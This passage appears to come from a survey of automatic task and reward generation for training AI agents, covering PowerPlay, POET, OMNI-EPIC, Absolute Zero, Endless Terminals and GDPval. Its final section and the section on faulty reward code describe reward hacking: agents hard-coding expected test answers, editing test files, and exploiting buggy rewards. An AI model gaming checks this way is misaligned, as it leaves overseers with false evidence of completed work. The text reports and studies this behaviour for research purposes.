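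A decade earlier, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) had proposed an even larger space, the set of all computable tasks. A task consists of an identifier that the solver can read and a program that checks whether the solver succeeded. The program can inspect a record of the whole attempt, so the space includes "visit every cell once" and "take the same action in both rooms". It also includes doing an old task faster or with less memory.

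*Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012) explains why the system should invent its own tasks: a human teacher generally doesn't know which tasks the solver can't do yet. PowerPlay finds them by searching for a task and an improvement to the solver at the same time:

1. Pick a candidate program and give it a limited amount of time.
2. Let it propose a new task.
3. Let it modify a copy of the current solver.
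4. Let it try to show that the old solver fails at the new task, while the modified one succeeds at it and at every earlier task.
5. If this works, keep the task and the new solver. Otherwise discard both and try another candidate.

The order in which PowerPlay searches determines which tasks it finds. In one version, a program of L bits gets 2^(−L) of the time limit, which doubles whenever the search runs out of candidates. With a limit of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. PowerPlay therefore favours tasks that are quick to describe, solve and check.

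Schmidhuber argues that the method won't stay stuck on trivial tasks, such as copying its input, because solvers generalise. A solver that has learned to copy a few inputs can soon copy them all, and copying then no longer counts as new. If the solver instead uses a separate piece of memory for every trivial task, it eventually runs out of room and has to find solutions that serve several tasks. He admits that the method is greedy, and that a long run of easy tasks can delay harder and more valuable ones.

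An unlimited supply of tasks also doesn't guarantee endless learning. In the strict version of PowerPlay, which never forgets a skill, each new solver can do a task that its predecessor couldn't, so no solver ever recurs. A solver that fits in n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible forms, so learning must stop after fewer than 2ⁿ successes. That number is enormous for any real computer, but learning still has an end point, as in the 2021 argument, although here the limit comes from the size of the learner rather than the size of the goal space.

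In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tried the idea on two small problems. In the first, a neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. The system invented each task by picking a point and requiring the network to reverse its current label for that point. At first, a straight line separated the two labels, but the boundary became more curved as tasks accumulated. The system was making progress by its own standard, although neither label was more correct than the other for any point.

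In the second experiment, a network moved a small window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. A task was to stop in a particular internal state after receiving a particular input. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system solved 340 tasks that it had generated itself. In 67 of these, it learned new sequences of movements, up to 27 steps long, and the other 273 simplified the network. Learning a new sequence changed, on average, fewer than three of the network's 1,120 connections, so the system was reusing nearly all of what it had already learned.

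It is harder to say what the network had learned to do. Srivastava and colleagues compared it to a baby at play, whose new skills may mean little to its parents. They expected such practice to help with tasks that people set, but didn't test this.

### Containing a goal is different from finding it

PowerPlay's space is still bounded in the sense used here, because a programming language has a fixed vocabulary. But that vocabulary can express every goal that a program can check from a record of the agent's experience. The space excludes only goals whose success leaves no trace in the record and goals that no program could judge.

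If some program can tell whether two people are friends, a space that contains every computable task includes that program. But nobody knows which program it is, so the space doesn't help anyone train an agent to be a good friend.

An agent is also very unlikely to find it by chance, because a random draw from the grid's 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions has about an 8 in 10²⁹ chance of producing a goal of the form "reach this one cell". A typical draw rewards about half the cells, so the goal is both pointless and too easy. For a cell in the middle of the grid, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one of its four neighbours carries a reward, so the agent could practise millions of these goals and learn little more than to take one step.

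Favouring short programs, as PowerPlay does, changes which goals come up but does not bring them closer to human interests. A given program of 100 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 100 bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. The throwing game with the bin and the rug took several hundred characters to describe. PowerPlay can reuse earlier programs, which makes some long ones quicker to describe, but it can only reuse programs it happened to find.

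A space that contains every reward function or every computable task still needs a rule for choosing which ones to sample. Meier and Mujika's method selects states just beyond the agent's reach, and PowerPlay selects whatever takes the least computation to add. Both rules keep an agent supplied with things it can learn, but neither contains information about what people value. To generate games that people would recognise, Davidson and colleagues had to learn their fitness measure from games people had made.

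Schmidhuber suggests something similar for PowerPlay. People could regularly insert their own tasks, which would leave useful code in the solver and make related tasks easier for the system to find. He warns that this may not always work, since practice on self-made tasks can also slow learning on tasks from outside. Inserting tasks would also make the system depend on people for tasks again.

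## OMNI-EPIC: a language model that writes the tasks and their rewards

A search through every computable task needs a way to identify the tasks people would care about. Language models learn a great deal from human writing about what people find worthwhile or dull, and OMNI-EPIC, a system from 2024, draws on that knowledge. A language model generates each task, then writes code for the simulated world, the reward function and the test of success. The idea grew out of earlier work with a two-legged robot on an obstacle course.

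### POET: obstacle courses that change with the walker

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, described an algorithm that produces problems and solves them at the same time. POET keeps a collection of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a neural network that is learning to walk a robot across it. It begins with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three steps:

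1. **Change the courses.** Once a robot scores at least 200, which usually means it can reach the far end, POET may copy its course with small random changes, such as wider gaps. It keeps the copy only if the robot scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the new course is neither hopeless nor trivial. Among these, it prefers the most unusual courses.
2. **Train.** Each network practises on its own course.
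3. **Swap.** POET tries out networks on one another's courses, and a better one replaces the current one.

Without swapping robots between courses, POET never solved a course in the hardest category. In one run with swapping, a robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand up to get over them. POET then put the upright walker back on the flat ground, where it reached a score of 349. The crouching robot reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

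Networks trained from scratch couldn't match these results. On three courses that POET had created and solved, they scored at most 39.6, far below the 230 that counted as success. They had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because a fall lost them 100 points.

POET never changes the goal, however. On every course, the robot earns the same reward at each step:

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in the body's tilt) − 0.00035 × (motor effort)

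The courses also vary in only five ways: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. The researchers set a maximum for each, so POET can eventually run out of harder courses.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when they appeared and that the system later solved. The original POET stopped adding to this count after about 20,000 rounds. The new version drew the ground with a small neural network, which can in theory produce any landscape at any level of detail, and its count was still rising after 60,000 rounds. The researchers still expected the count to stop rising eventually, because the robot can physically cross only so many landscapes. The neural network allowed many more landscapes but hardly broadened the range of tasks, since every task was still to walk to the right.

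### A space that can express any learning environment

POET's simulator can't produce doors, tyre swings, swimming, chess or mathematics. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) lists these gaps and calls a way of describing environments *Darwin complete* if it can create any possible learning environment. The name imitates "Turing complete", the term for programming languages that can express any computation.

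General-purpose code seems to qualify. A Python program can define a world, its rules and a reward, so in principle Python covers every environment a computer can simulate.

In practice, there are three obstacles. Somebody has to write the program, and a world with convincing water or weather takes a lot of code. The agent also needs a body and senses that suit the task. A robot without a microphone can't learn to follow a tune. And something has to pick out the useful programs. Clune warns that a fully expressive space may be too large to search, and suggests that it might help to stay inside a physics simulator, where the skills are also more likely to be relevant to our world.

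This leaves open what should make one environment better than another. Clune's most promising suggestion is to favour environments where an agent makes progress, and does so faster because of what it has learned elsewhere. That would rule out arbitrary puzzles with nothing in common, but it would give the generator no information about what people care about, which *AI-GAs* lists as a major open question.

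### OMNI: asking a language model what is interesting

An agent could spend forever learning to lay out cutlery in slightly different ways. Each layout is new and learnable, but few people would find the hundredth interesting. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that formulas for novelty or curiosity keep failing on cases like this because agents find trivial ways to score well on them. They propose instead asking a language model which tasks are interesting.

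OMNI first gives each task a weight that depends on how fast the agent's success at it is changing. It then gives a language model a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of each task the model predicts to be boring by 0.001, then draws the next task at random according to the weights.

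One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. The researchers counted 15 tasks about gathering materials and making tools as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which were repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent were improving equally fast on the interesting and boring tasks, and not at all on the hard ones, it would spend 15/105 of its practice, or about 14%, on interesting tasks without the language model. If the model labeled every task correctly and boring tasks were given a weight of 0.001, that share would rise to 15/(15 + 90 × 0.001), or 99.4%.

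Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. In Crafter, though, people had already decided which tasks were interesting and which were boring, and the difference was easy to see. A model that can recognise "collect 7 wood" as a repeat may still judge harder cases poorly. OMNI also needed an existing environment, so the model could only judge tasks that the environment allowed.

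### One cycle of OMNI-EPIC

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed part of that restriction by letting the language model write the environments too. Their system keeps an archive of tasks, each stored as a description in words and a Python program. In one run, the archive already held a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The next tasks came about as follows:

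1. **Retrieve.** The system picks a task from the archive at random and looks up the ones most similar to it, including tasks that agents failed to learn.
2. **Propose.** A language model reads these and describes a new task, such as crossing a bridge with both gaps and moving segments.
3. **Write the code.** A language model turns the description into a program. One function puts the robot and the bridge in their starting positions, and another moves the segments. A third computes the reward, which grows as the robot advances, and a fourth stops the attempt if the robot falls off. There is also a function that tests for success. If the program doesn't run, the model sees the error messages and tries to repair it, up to five times.
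4. **Check for interest.** A language model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the whole archive. If it adds nothing interesting, the system throws it away.
5. **Train.** An agent learns the task by reinforcement learning. It starts from the network that mastered the most similar earlier task, in this case the bridge with moving segments.
6. **Test.** The success function decides whether the agent has done it. If not, the model can change the reward or simplify the world, and training resumes. This can happen only a limited number of times.
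7. **File.** The task enters the archive as a success or a failure, and the cycle begins again.

Step 4 includes a second opinion because the model that proposes a task sees only a small part of the archive, and because language models tend to be better at judging ideas than at coming up with good ones.

The reward and the success test serve different purposes. For the task "run forward", the test might check whether the robot has passed a certain point. If the reward came only at that point, an untrained robot would learn nothing until it happened to get there, so the reward function rewards forward speed from the first step.

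### Two sets of runs

The researchers first ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 rounds without training any agents, assuming that every task could be solved. The run began with three short task descriptions, none of which involved moving objects. The language model then proposed tasks involving moving platforms, levers and buttons, football against an opponent, and a search for a person in a two-storey building. Many tasks were variations on a theme. In several, for instance, the robot had to fetch something, but one took place outdoors, another in connected rooms, and another on two levels joined by a ramp.

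This run is good evidence that a language model can keep proposing varied tasks for a while, but it provides no evidence about whether an agent could learn them.

Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the system discarded one more as uninteresting. The failures influenced later tasks. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. After another agent failed to get through an obstacle course, the model proposed one with fewer obstacles.

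To measure variety in the longer runs, the researchers used a separate model to turn each task's description and code into a list of numbers. They reduced each list to a point on a plane, divided the plane into cells, and counted how many cells contained at least one task. They compared the full system with a version that had no archive and another that had neither the request for interesting tasks nor the check for interest. Over three repeats, the full system filled significantly more cells than either version.

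For the runs with training, the researchers adapted the count from *Enhanced POET*. A task counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard, an agent eventually solved it, and a language model classified it as interesting given the earlier tasks. The full system again beat both reduced versions, and its count kept rising for as long as the researchers could keep the run going.

Both measures have a weakness. The first measures differences in text, but two programs with quite different text can demand the same skill. The second uses a language model to judge a language model's output, and if both overlook the same problem, the count will go up anyway. The runs with training were also too short to show whether the supply of tasks would ever run out.

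The researchers had 50 people judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The people's verdicts matched the success function's 72.7% of the time, which is low for a test the system relies on to determine what its agents can do.

### What the simulator, the body and the prompts still fix

OMNI-EPIC can express some goals that XLand could not. Its robot has a jump action and its programs can count, so "jump twice" takes only a few lines of code.

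But all the code has to run in one physics simulator, PyBullet, which Faldor and colleagues say keeps the system from being Darwin complete. They suggest letting the model install other simulators or write new ones, which would require more capable models.

The robot is a copy of R2D2 from *Star Wars*, with six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. Its camera produces images of 64 by 64 pixels. It has no hand, so it can push a ball but not throw one. OMNI-EPIC can work with other robots, but the researchers chose this one because it learns quickly.

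A robot's limited body can change what a task means. In one task from the long run, the robot must tidy a building site by picking up 15 pieces of debris, one at a time, and putting each in the correct bin. Since the robot can't pick anything up, the code counts a piece as "picked up" once the robot touches it and as "placed" once it touches the right bin. The code doesn't enforce the limit of one piece at a time. The description also calls for an excavator that swings its arm back and forth, but in the code it is a ball that moves in a circle.

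The prompts constrain the search too, since they describe the robot and instruct the language model to look for tasks that are interesting, new and within the agent's reach. People also wrote the three tasks that start each run. So people decided what sort of goal the model should look for, although they don't choose the individual goals.

Code alone can't check every goal. Faldor and colleagues give the example of arranging boxes to resemble an elephant. A program can read the position of each box, but nobody knows how to write a short test for whether the arrangement looks like an elephant. They tried judging success with models that can interpret images, but found them too inaccurate in 2024.

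### Later systems, and who sets their objective

OMNI-EPIC has no final objective beyond the next interesting task. Several newer systems give a model a narrower job.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to prepare an agent for one game, Craftax, which combines survival, toolmaking and dungeon exploration. The model writes practice levels as code and can change the landscape, the agent's equipment and rules such as how much damage an enemy does. One early level gave the agent materials and a ready-made workshop so it could learn to make iron armour. Once the agent could do this, the model wrote a version without the workshop and with fewer materials. Later levels added more enemies and sent the agent deeper underground.

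Each level has a goal, which the model puts together from achievements that already exist in Craftax. The agent receives the game's usual rewards plus a bonus for reaching the level's goal:

bonus = the larger of a fixed minimum and 2 × (the agent's recent average score in the full game)

An agent that has been averaging 20 points would get a bonus of 40, provided the minimum is lower. The bonus turned out to be necessary because Craftax gives many easy rewards for things like eating and collecting wood. Without a bonus, agents collected these rewards and ignored the goal, so the language model couldn't tell whether a level was too hard or the agent wasn't attempting it.

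After two billion steps, agents trained this way scored 48.55 on unfamiliar Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, an agent that had practised the ordinary game. They made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15% for the best alternative on that task. They also defeated a gnome warrior, a type of enemy, in 15% of attempts, while agents trained by other methods never did.

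The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the language model could choose goals but not reshape the world, the score fell to 42.82. When it had no information about the agent's progress or earlier levels, the score fell to 41.12, no better than ordinary practice. To improve on ordinary practice, the generated levels therefore had to respond to what the agent could already do.

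Craftax's designers wrote the target objective, and every generated level is meant to help the agent reach it. Mitsides and colleagues note that the model also can't invent new physical laws or game mechanics. Their system is good evidence that a language model can supply useful steps towards a known goal, but not that it can supply the goals themselves.

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) leaves the model even less to write. Its agents control squads of soldiers in the video game *StarCraft*. A model that can interpret video analyzes a recorded battle and picks the next task from a fixed list of maps and difficulty levels. The benchmark's designers set the objective, which is always to eliminate the enemy.

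Watching the battle can show progress that isn't reflected in the score. In one case, a squad gained a clear advantage in numbers but lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, but the model kept it on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

The researchers compared this method with a version that received only the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. After extra training on three maps that neither version had used before, the squads won these shares of their battles:

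| Map | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 soldiers against 4 of another type | 84% | 0% |
| 8 soldiers of two types against the same | 76% | 21% |
| 10 soldiers against 11 of the same type | 53% | 51% |

Each average comes from only five runs, and results vary a lot between runs, but the first gap is too large to be due to chance. Pantè and colleagues also criticise OMNI-EPIC for needing a simulator that lets a program build new environments, which many existing games don't allow. Their own method needs only a picture of what is going on, but it can never add a task to the list.

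Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), an agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, comes closer to what OMNI-EPIC was designed to do. A Gemini model proposes tasks within worlds that people chose and scores the agent's attempts, so no game designer or programmer has to write a reward for each task. The tasks can include goals that would be awkward to test in code, but the rewards are only as reliable as Gemini's judgement.

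### When the reward code rewards the wrong thing

Reward code written by a language model can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. Faldor and colleagues published many of the programs from their runs, and some have this flaw.

In one task, the robot must push a cube into a target zone. The program has a variable for the distance from the cube to the zone, but sets it to the distance from the *robot* to the zone. The robot can therefore get 7 points at every step by driving into the zone and staying there, without touching the cube. Standing still elsewhere in the arena gets it 2 points per step. A nearly identical task from the same run measures the distance correctly.

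Another task is to set off a chain of ten dominoes. The reward function counts a domino as fallen only while it is moving downwards. The robot gains 10 points when a domino starts to fall and loses 10 when that domino comes to rest, so the total before discounting is zero. An attempt passes the success test as soon as any domino is moving downwards, even without a chain reaction.

Faldor and colleagues partly address this problem by training the agent on the reward function but not on the success test, so training doesn't reward the agent for finding loopholes in the test. If an agent learns to exploit a faulty reward, it will fail a sound test, and the language model can try again.

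This works only if the test is sound. In the cube task, the model made the same mistake in both functions, so a robot that parks in the zone passes without pushing the cube. This can easily happen because the same model writes both functions from the same description. Once the archive lists cube-pushing as a success, the model may propose harder pushing tasks, and the agent may start them with a network that never learned to push.

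IMAGINE's agents coped with a fair number of impossible goals, but that is weak evidence that a few tasks with faulty rewards would do little harm among many good ones. An impossible goal only wastes practice, because the agent never gets a reward for it, whereas a faulty reward teaches the agent a behavior under the wrong name.

Better language models should make fewer of these mistakes. They may help in other ways too. In *Dreaming in Code*, agents scored 44.38 with a small language model and 48.55 with the largest one, although most of the reward in that system comes from the game. For now, using a game's own rewards is the more dependable remedy, but it again limits the agent to goals that the game's designers thought to reward.

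### The language model's taste

Python can express any computable task, but even with perfect reward code, OMNI-EPIC would try only the tasks that its language model proposes and rates as interesting. The range of tasks could therefore be narrow in practice.

Faldor and colleagues reply that they searched online for the environments their system had generated and couldn't find them. They also expect a growing archive to push the model beyond the human examples it learned from, though they haven't tested this. The search suggests that the model isn't copying, but new tasks can still be based on things people already do, such as football, rescue and tidying up.

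A better reply comes from the ablation, in which the researchers stopped asking for interesting tasks and the tasks became less varied. Asking for interesting tasks therefore widens the range that the same model produces. But the experiment can't show what the model never proposes under either condition. The check in step 4 leaves a record of what it rejects, but it rejected only one task out of 23 in the run described above. Most of the selection happens earlier, when the model generates tasks, and leaves no record.

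The method is also meant to narrow the range of tasks somewhat, since most computable tasks are pointless. The more worrying losses are tasks that look dull but are steps toward later achievements. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which steps a distant achievement will need, and point out that microwave ovens came from people studying radar rather than better ways to heat food. POET kept its course with small stumps because the robot's score there was in the right range, and the robot learned to stand up on that course. A model that judges whether tasks are interesting might have kept the course too, but it would have had to predict that a few stumps would be useful before any robot had learned from them.

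## Training tasks for language models: human suppliers and automatic generators

OMNI-EPIC wrote tasks for a small robot in a physics simulator, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models that work as agents, writing code, running commands and producing documents. Their developers also train them by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks. Each task comes with a *checker*, a program or model that determines whether an attempt succeeded and supplies the reward. When the checker is a program, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

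### One task and its parts

Here is an invented task of this kind, about a faulty function for finding the median (the middle value) of a list of numbers:

```
INSTRUCTION
  median([4, 1, 3, 2]) should return 2.5
  but returns 3. Fix stats.py.

TOOLS
  a terminal, one command per turn,
  at most 16 turns

STARTING FILES
  stats.py:
    def median(xs):
        xs = sorted(xs)
        return xs[len(xs) // 2]

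CHECKER (hidden from the agent)
  median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
  median([10, 20]) == 15
```

The agent reads the instruction, opens the file and tries commands until it declares that it has finished or runs out of turns. The checker then runs its two tests, and the attempt gets a reward of 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise. The function initially returns the larger of the two middle numbers when a list has an even length, so it returns 20 for [10, 20] and fails. An agent that changes it to average the two middle numbers gets the reward.

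The instruction is the goal description and the checker is the reward function. The terminal and the files provide the environment and the starting situation. The tests stay hidden because an agent that saw them could add a line returning 15 for the list [10, 20] without fixing the fault.

### Who makes the tasks

Laboratories build some of these collections themselves. For example, *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment that a team at the Chinese company Ant Group built to teach its own language model, Ling-3.0-Flash, to write small web applications.

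Specialist firms also build environments. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported in July that the Californian start-up had raised $40 million from two venture capital firms and individual investors, some of whom work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Bespoke Labs builds imitation companies, with large codebases, logs, support tickets, email and chat threads, where agents can practise jobs that take hours or days. One funding round is a poor guide to the size of the market, but it shows that investors expect developers to pay for such environments.

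Tasks also come from shared libraries. The company Prime Intellect runs a public Environments Hub, where people exchange environments for training and testing. SWE-Gym contains 2,438 Python tasks made from problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. The people who filed those reports wanted working software and weren't trying to teach an agent, so the tasks at least reflect goals that people had.

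Making tasks by hand is slow, however. According to *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026), existing benchmarks for terminal work have hundreds of tasks at most, which is far too few for training. This shortage is the main reason for generating tasks automatically.

### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own puzzles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model as both a proposer, which writes small Python puzzles, and a solver, which tries to solve them. Python checks the answers, so nobody has to supply the correct ones.

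Every puzzle involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Suppose the program squares a whole number and adds up the digits of the result. The input 12 gives 144, so the output is 9. The model can practise on this in three ways:

- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 12, and has to predict the output.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 9, and has to find an input that produces it. The checker runs the program on the answer, so 3 is as good as 12.
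- **Induction.** The solver sees a few pairs, such as 12 → 9 and 5 → 7, with a short description, and has to write the program. The checker also tries the solver's program on pairs that it kept back.

Python runs each proposed program before the puzzle goes into the store. It rejects programs that crash, that use certain risky packages, or that give different outputs when run twice. (A program that tosses a coin would still get through half the time.)

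The proposer also needs a reward, or it might write the same trivial puzzle forever. The solver therefore makes several attempts at each new puzzle. If r̄ is the share that succeed, the proposer earns

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. With seven successes the reward is 0.125, and with eight or none it is zero.

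Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, though the formula gives the highest reward, 0.875, for a puzzle that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. Their description is consistent with the formula because the solver often fails all eight attempts at a very hard puzzle, and the proposer then gets no reward. If the solver's true success rate on a puzzle is q, the proposer's expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which is largest when q is about 0.26.

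Training began from one trivial example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The researchers then tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, on coding and mathematics problems written by people. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had never practised mathematics problems. Its combined score of 50.4 beat the 48.6 of the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. Llama 3.1-8B, a model from another family, improved much less, from 16.0 to 19.2, and produced some reasoning that the researchers found alarming.

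This is good evidence that self-made puzzles can improve a model's general reasoning. But "zero data" refers only to the tasks. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The amount of code mattered, since the coding variant of Qwen started behind the ordinary one in mathematics and finished ahead of it.

Absolute Zero resembles PowerPlay, which also searched for tasks just beyond the solver's current ability. But its range of tasks is narrower, because the solver always has to work out a program's output, its input or the program itself, and the programs can't involve chance. The proposer's reward also doesn't depend on whether a puzzle is worth solving, so a program that sums the digits of a square earns the same reward as an equally hard one that schedules hospital shifts.

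### Endless Terminals: filtering by a stronger model

Gandhi and colleagues generate tasks that look more like work, such as sorting log files or repairing a configuration. Their method has four stages:

1. **Describe.** A language model receives a random combination of category, difficulty and scenario, for instance an engineer who is debugging logs. It writes a request, together with private notes on the exact file contents and expected results.
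2. **Build.** A model writes the recipe for a container, an isolated system with the necessary files, and tests that everything is in place. If these tests fail, it sees the errors and can try again, for up to three rounds.
3. **Write the checker.** A model writes the tests for the finished task. They have to fail in the starting state, so an agent can't earn the reward by doing nothing.
4. **Filter.** OpenAI's model o3 makes 16 attempts. The task stays in the collection if at least one of them succeeds.

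The last stage threw out roughly half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. Three small models then trained on them, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. This table gives their success rates before and after, both on new tasks from the same generator and on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of harder tasks that people put together:

| Model | Generated tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
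| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (already trained on examples of terminal work) | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The models clearly learned something that carries over to other tasks, but they improved mostly on the kind of task the generator produces. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model from 2025, solved 42.8% of TerminalBench 2.0 with more turns and a more elaborate set-up. The best of the three trained models often got stuck repeating the same commands.

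Gandhi and colleagues call the o3 filter a "capability ceiling". The filter discards tasks that o3 fails in all 16 attempts. It is meant to remove impossible tasks, such as a request that contradicts its own tests, but it can also discard tasks that are only very hard. If o3 has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has about an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of failing all 16, so the filter would probably discard the task. A stronger model would raise the ceiling without removing it. About half of the remaining tasks were ones that o3 solved every time, so they are useful for training weaker models but not o3's successors.

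Absolute Zero avoids this limit because running a program gives the correct output even if no model can predict it. It keeps valid puzzles that the solver has never solved, since they may become useful later. But this approach works only where the generator can compute the answer without solving the problem.

There is also a limit on the kind of request. The generated tasks are more like problems in a programming contest than like what people ask of an assistant, Gandhi and colleagues admit. Someone who writes "tidy up this folder" may not know exactly what they want until the agent asks. A generator can't easily produce such a task, since the checker needs a definite end state. (Richard Sutton, who stated the reward hypothesis, objects to relying on synthetic data at all.)

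### GDPval: starting from the jobs people do

Both generators begin with what a computer can check. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead began with what people do for a living, then looked for a way to judge it. GDPval is a test rather than a training collection, but it is one of the more systematic attempts to cover paid work.

The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and looked within each for the five mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had a language model label every task as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones.

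Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, or 1,320 in all, based on things they had produced at work. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and may involve spreadsheets, design files or video.

O*NET describes what people do but, like the psychologists' lists of motives, does not supply a reward function. GDPval uses human judgement in place of one. Experts compare two or more pieces of work on the same task, without knowing who or what produced them, and say which is better. In 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

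The 44 occupations are about one in nineteen of the 831 in the wage figures. An occupation whose tasks are 55% digital is left out entirely, and one whose tasks are 65% digital is included without its physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that depend on talking to other people, private data, specialised commercial software or a great deal of unwritten know-how. Each task comes with its full context, whereas people in real jobs often have to work out what needs doing.

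Some of these omissions are temporary, and the researchers plan to add more occupations and more interaction. Others result from selecting occupations by wages, which gives no weight to unpaid activities, even those that fill much of a person's life. Raising one's own children is missing, and so is nearly everything on Talevich and colleagues' list of motives, including having close friends. Even a complete GDPval would cover only the economy, which is a large part of what people do.

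Expert grading is also too slow for training. One comparison took more than an hour, and the main results needed nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of grading per model. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore trained a model to imitate the graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time. The experts themselves often disagreed about which piece of work was better, and agreed with one another only slightly more, 71% of the time.

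### Scoring by written criteria

A cheaper way to judge work that has no single right answer is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria a good result must meet, and have a language model check each one. Jin and colleagues use rubrics for web applications, where two very different programs can both be good answers to the same request.

Take a request for a kitchen timer. One criterion might be that the page shows 00:00 when it opens, and another that pressing "start" begins the countdown. People write these criteria with help from a language model. The score then comes in stages:

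- 0 if the output has the wrong format or the code contains errors
- 0.1 if the code looks valid but would fail when it runs
- 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P) if it runs, where P adds up the penalties for unmet criteria

If a timer runs but has penalties of 0.3 and 0.1, P is 0.4 and the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. A cap on P keeps the reward of any working application above 0.2. The stages help because the model writes several applications for each request and learns from how they compare. If every imperfect timer got 0, the model couldn't learn that a timer with a broken button is better than one that doesn't run.

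The judging model also marks the lines of code it identifies as the cause of each fault. When an application scores below its group's average, those lines count three times as much as usual in the update.

After this training, the model passed 41.25% of one benchmark of web applications, up from 26.85% before reinforcement learning. Its score on a second benchmark rose from 71.71 to 76.19. These gains are useful, but the judge infers how an application would behave from its code, so it can be wrong about what a user would see. A rubric also contains only what somebody thought to include, so a silent timer can get full marks if nobody wrote that the timer should make a sound at the end.

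Creative writing is harder to judge because it isn't clear what the criteria should be. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists several known faults of language models as judges: they give higher scores to writing that resembles their own, they favour answers in certain positions in the prompt, and their scores are poorly calibrated. An agent that learns from such a judge may simply learn its biases.

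Jiang and colleagues replace the judge with a probability measure. Each prompt has a reference text, and they calculate how likely the model would be to write that text after its own reasoning and answer. If the model makes eight attempts, one that makes the reference text more likely than six of the other seven do earns 6/7, or about 0.86. A second part of the reward counts the times the model stops to reconsider and the reference text becomes more likely as a result.

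With this method, Llama 3.1-8B's average score on a set of benchmarks, mostly for writing, rose from 18.47 to 40.97. But language models scored the writing benchmarks, so the result relies on the kind of judge that the method was meant to replace. The reward also requires a reference text and favours whatever leads towards that text, so a good story with a different plot could receive very little reward.

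### Passing the check without doing the task

Any checker is a stand-in for what somebody wants. An agent could correct the faulty median function, but it could also write special cases for the lists it expects in the tests, or change the tests if it can reach them. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. XLand's agent did something similar when it kept dropping the ball to collect reward while the ball fell.

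*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language model that read the agents' work was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Efroni's remedy is to plant loopholes whose use a program can detect, which gives reliable counts, but only for those loopholes.

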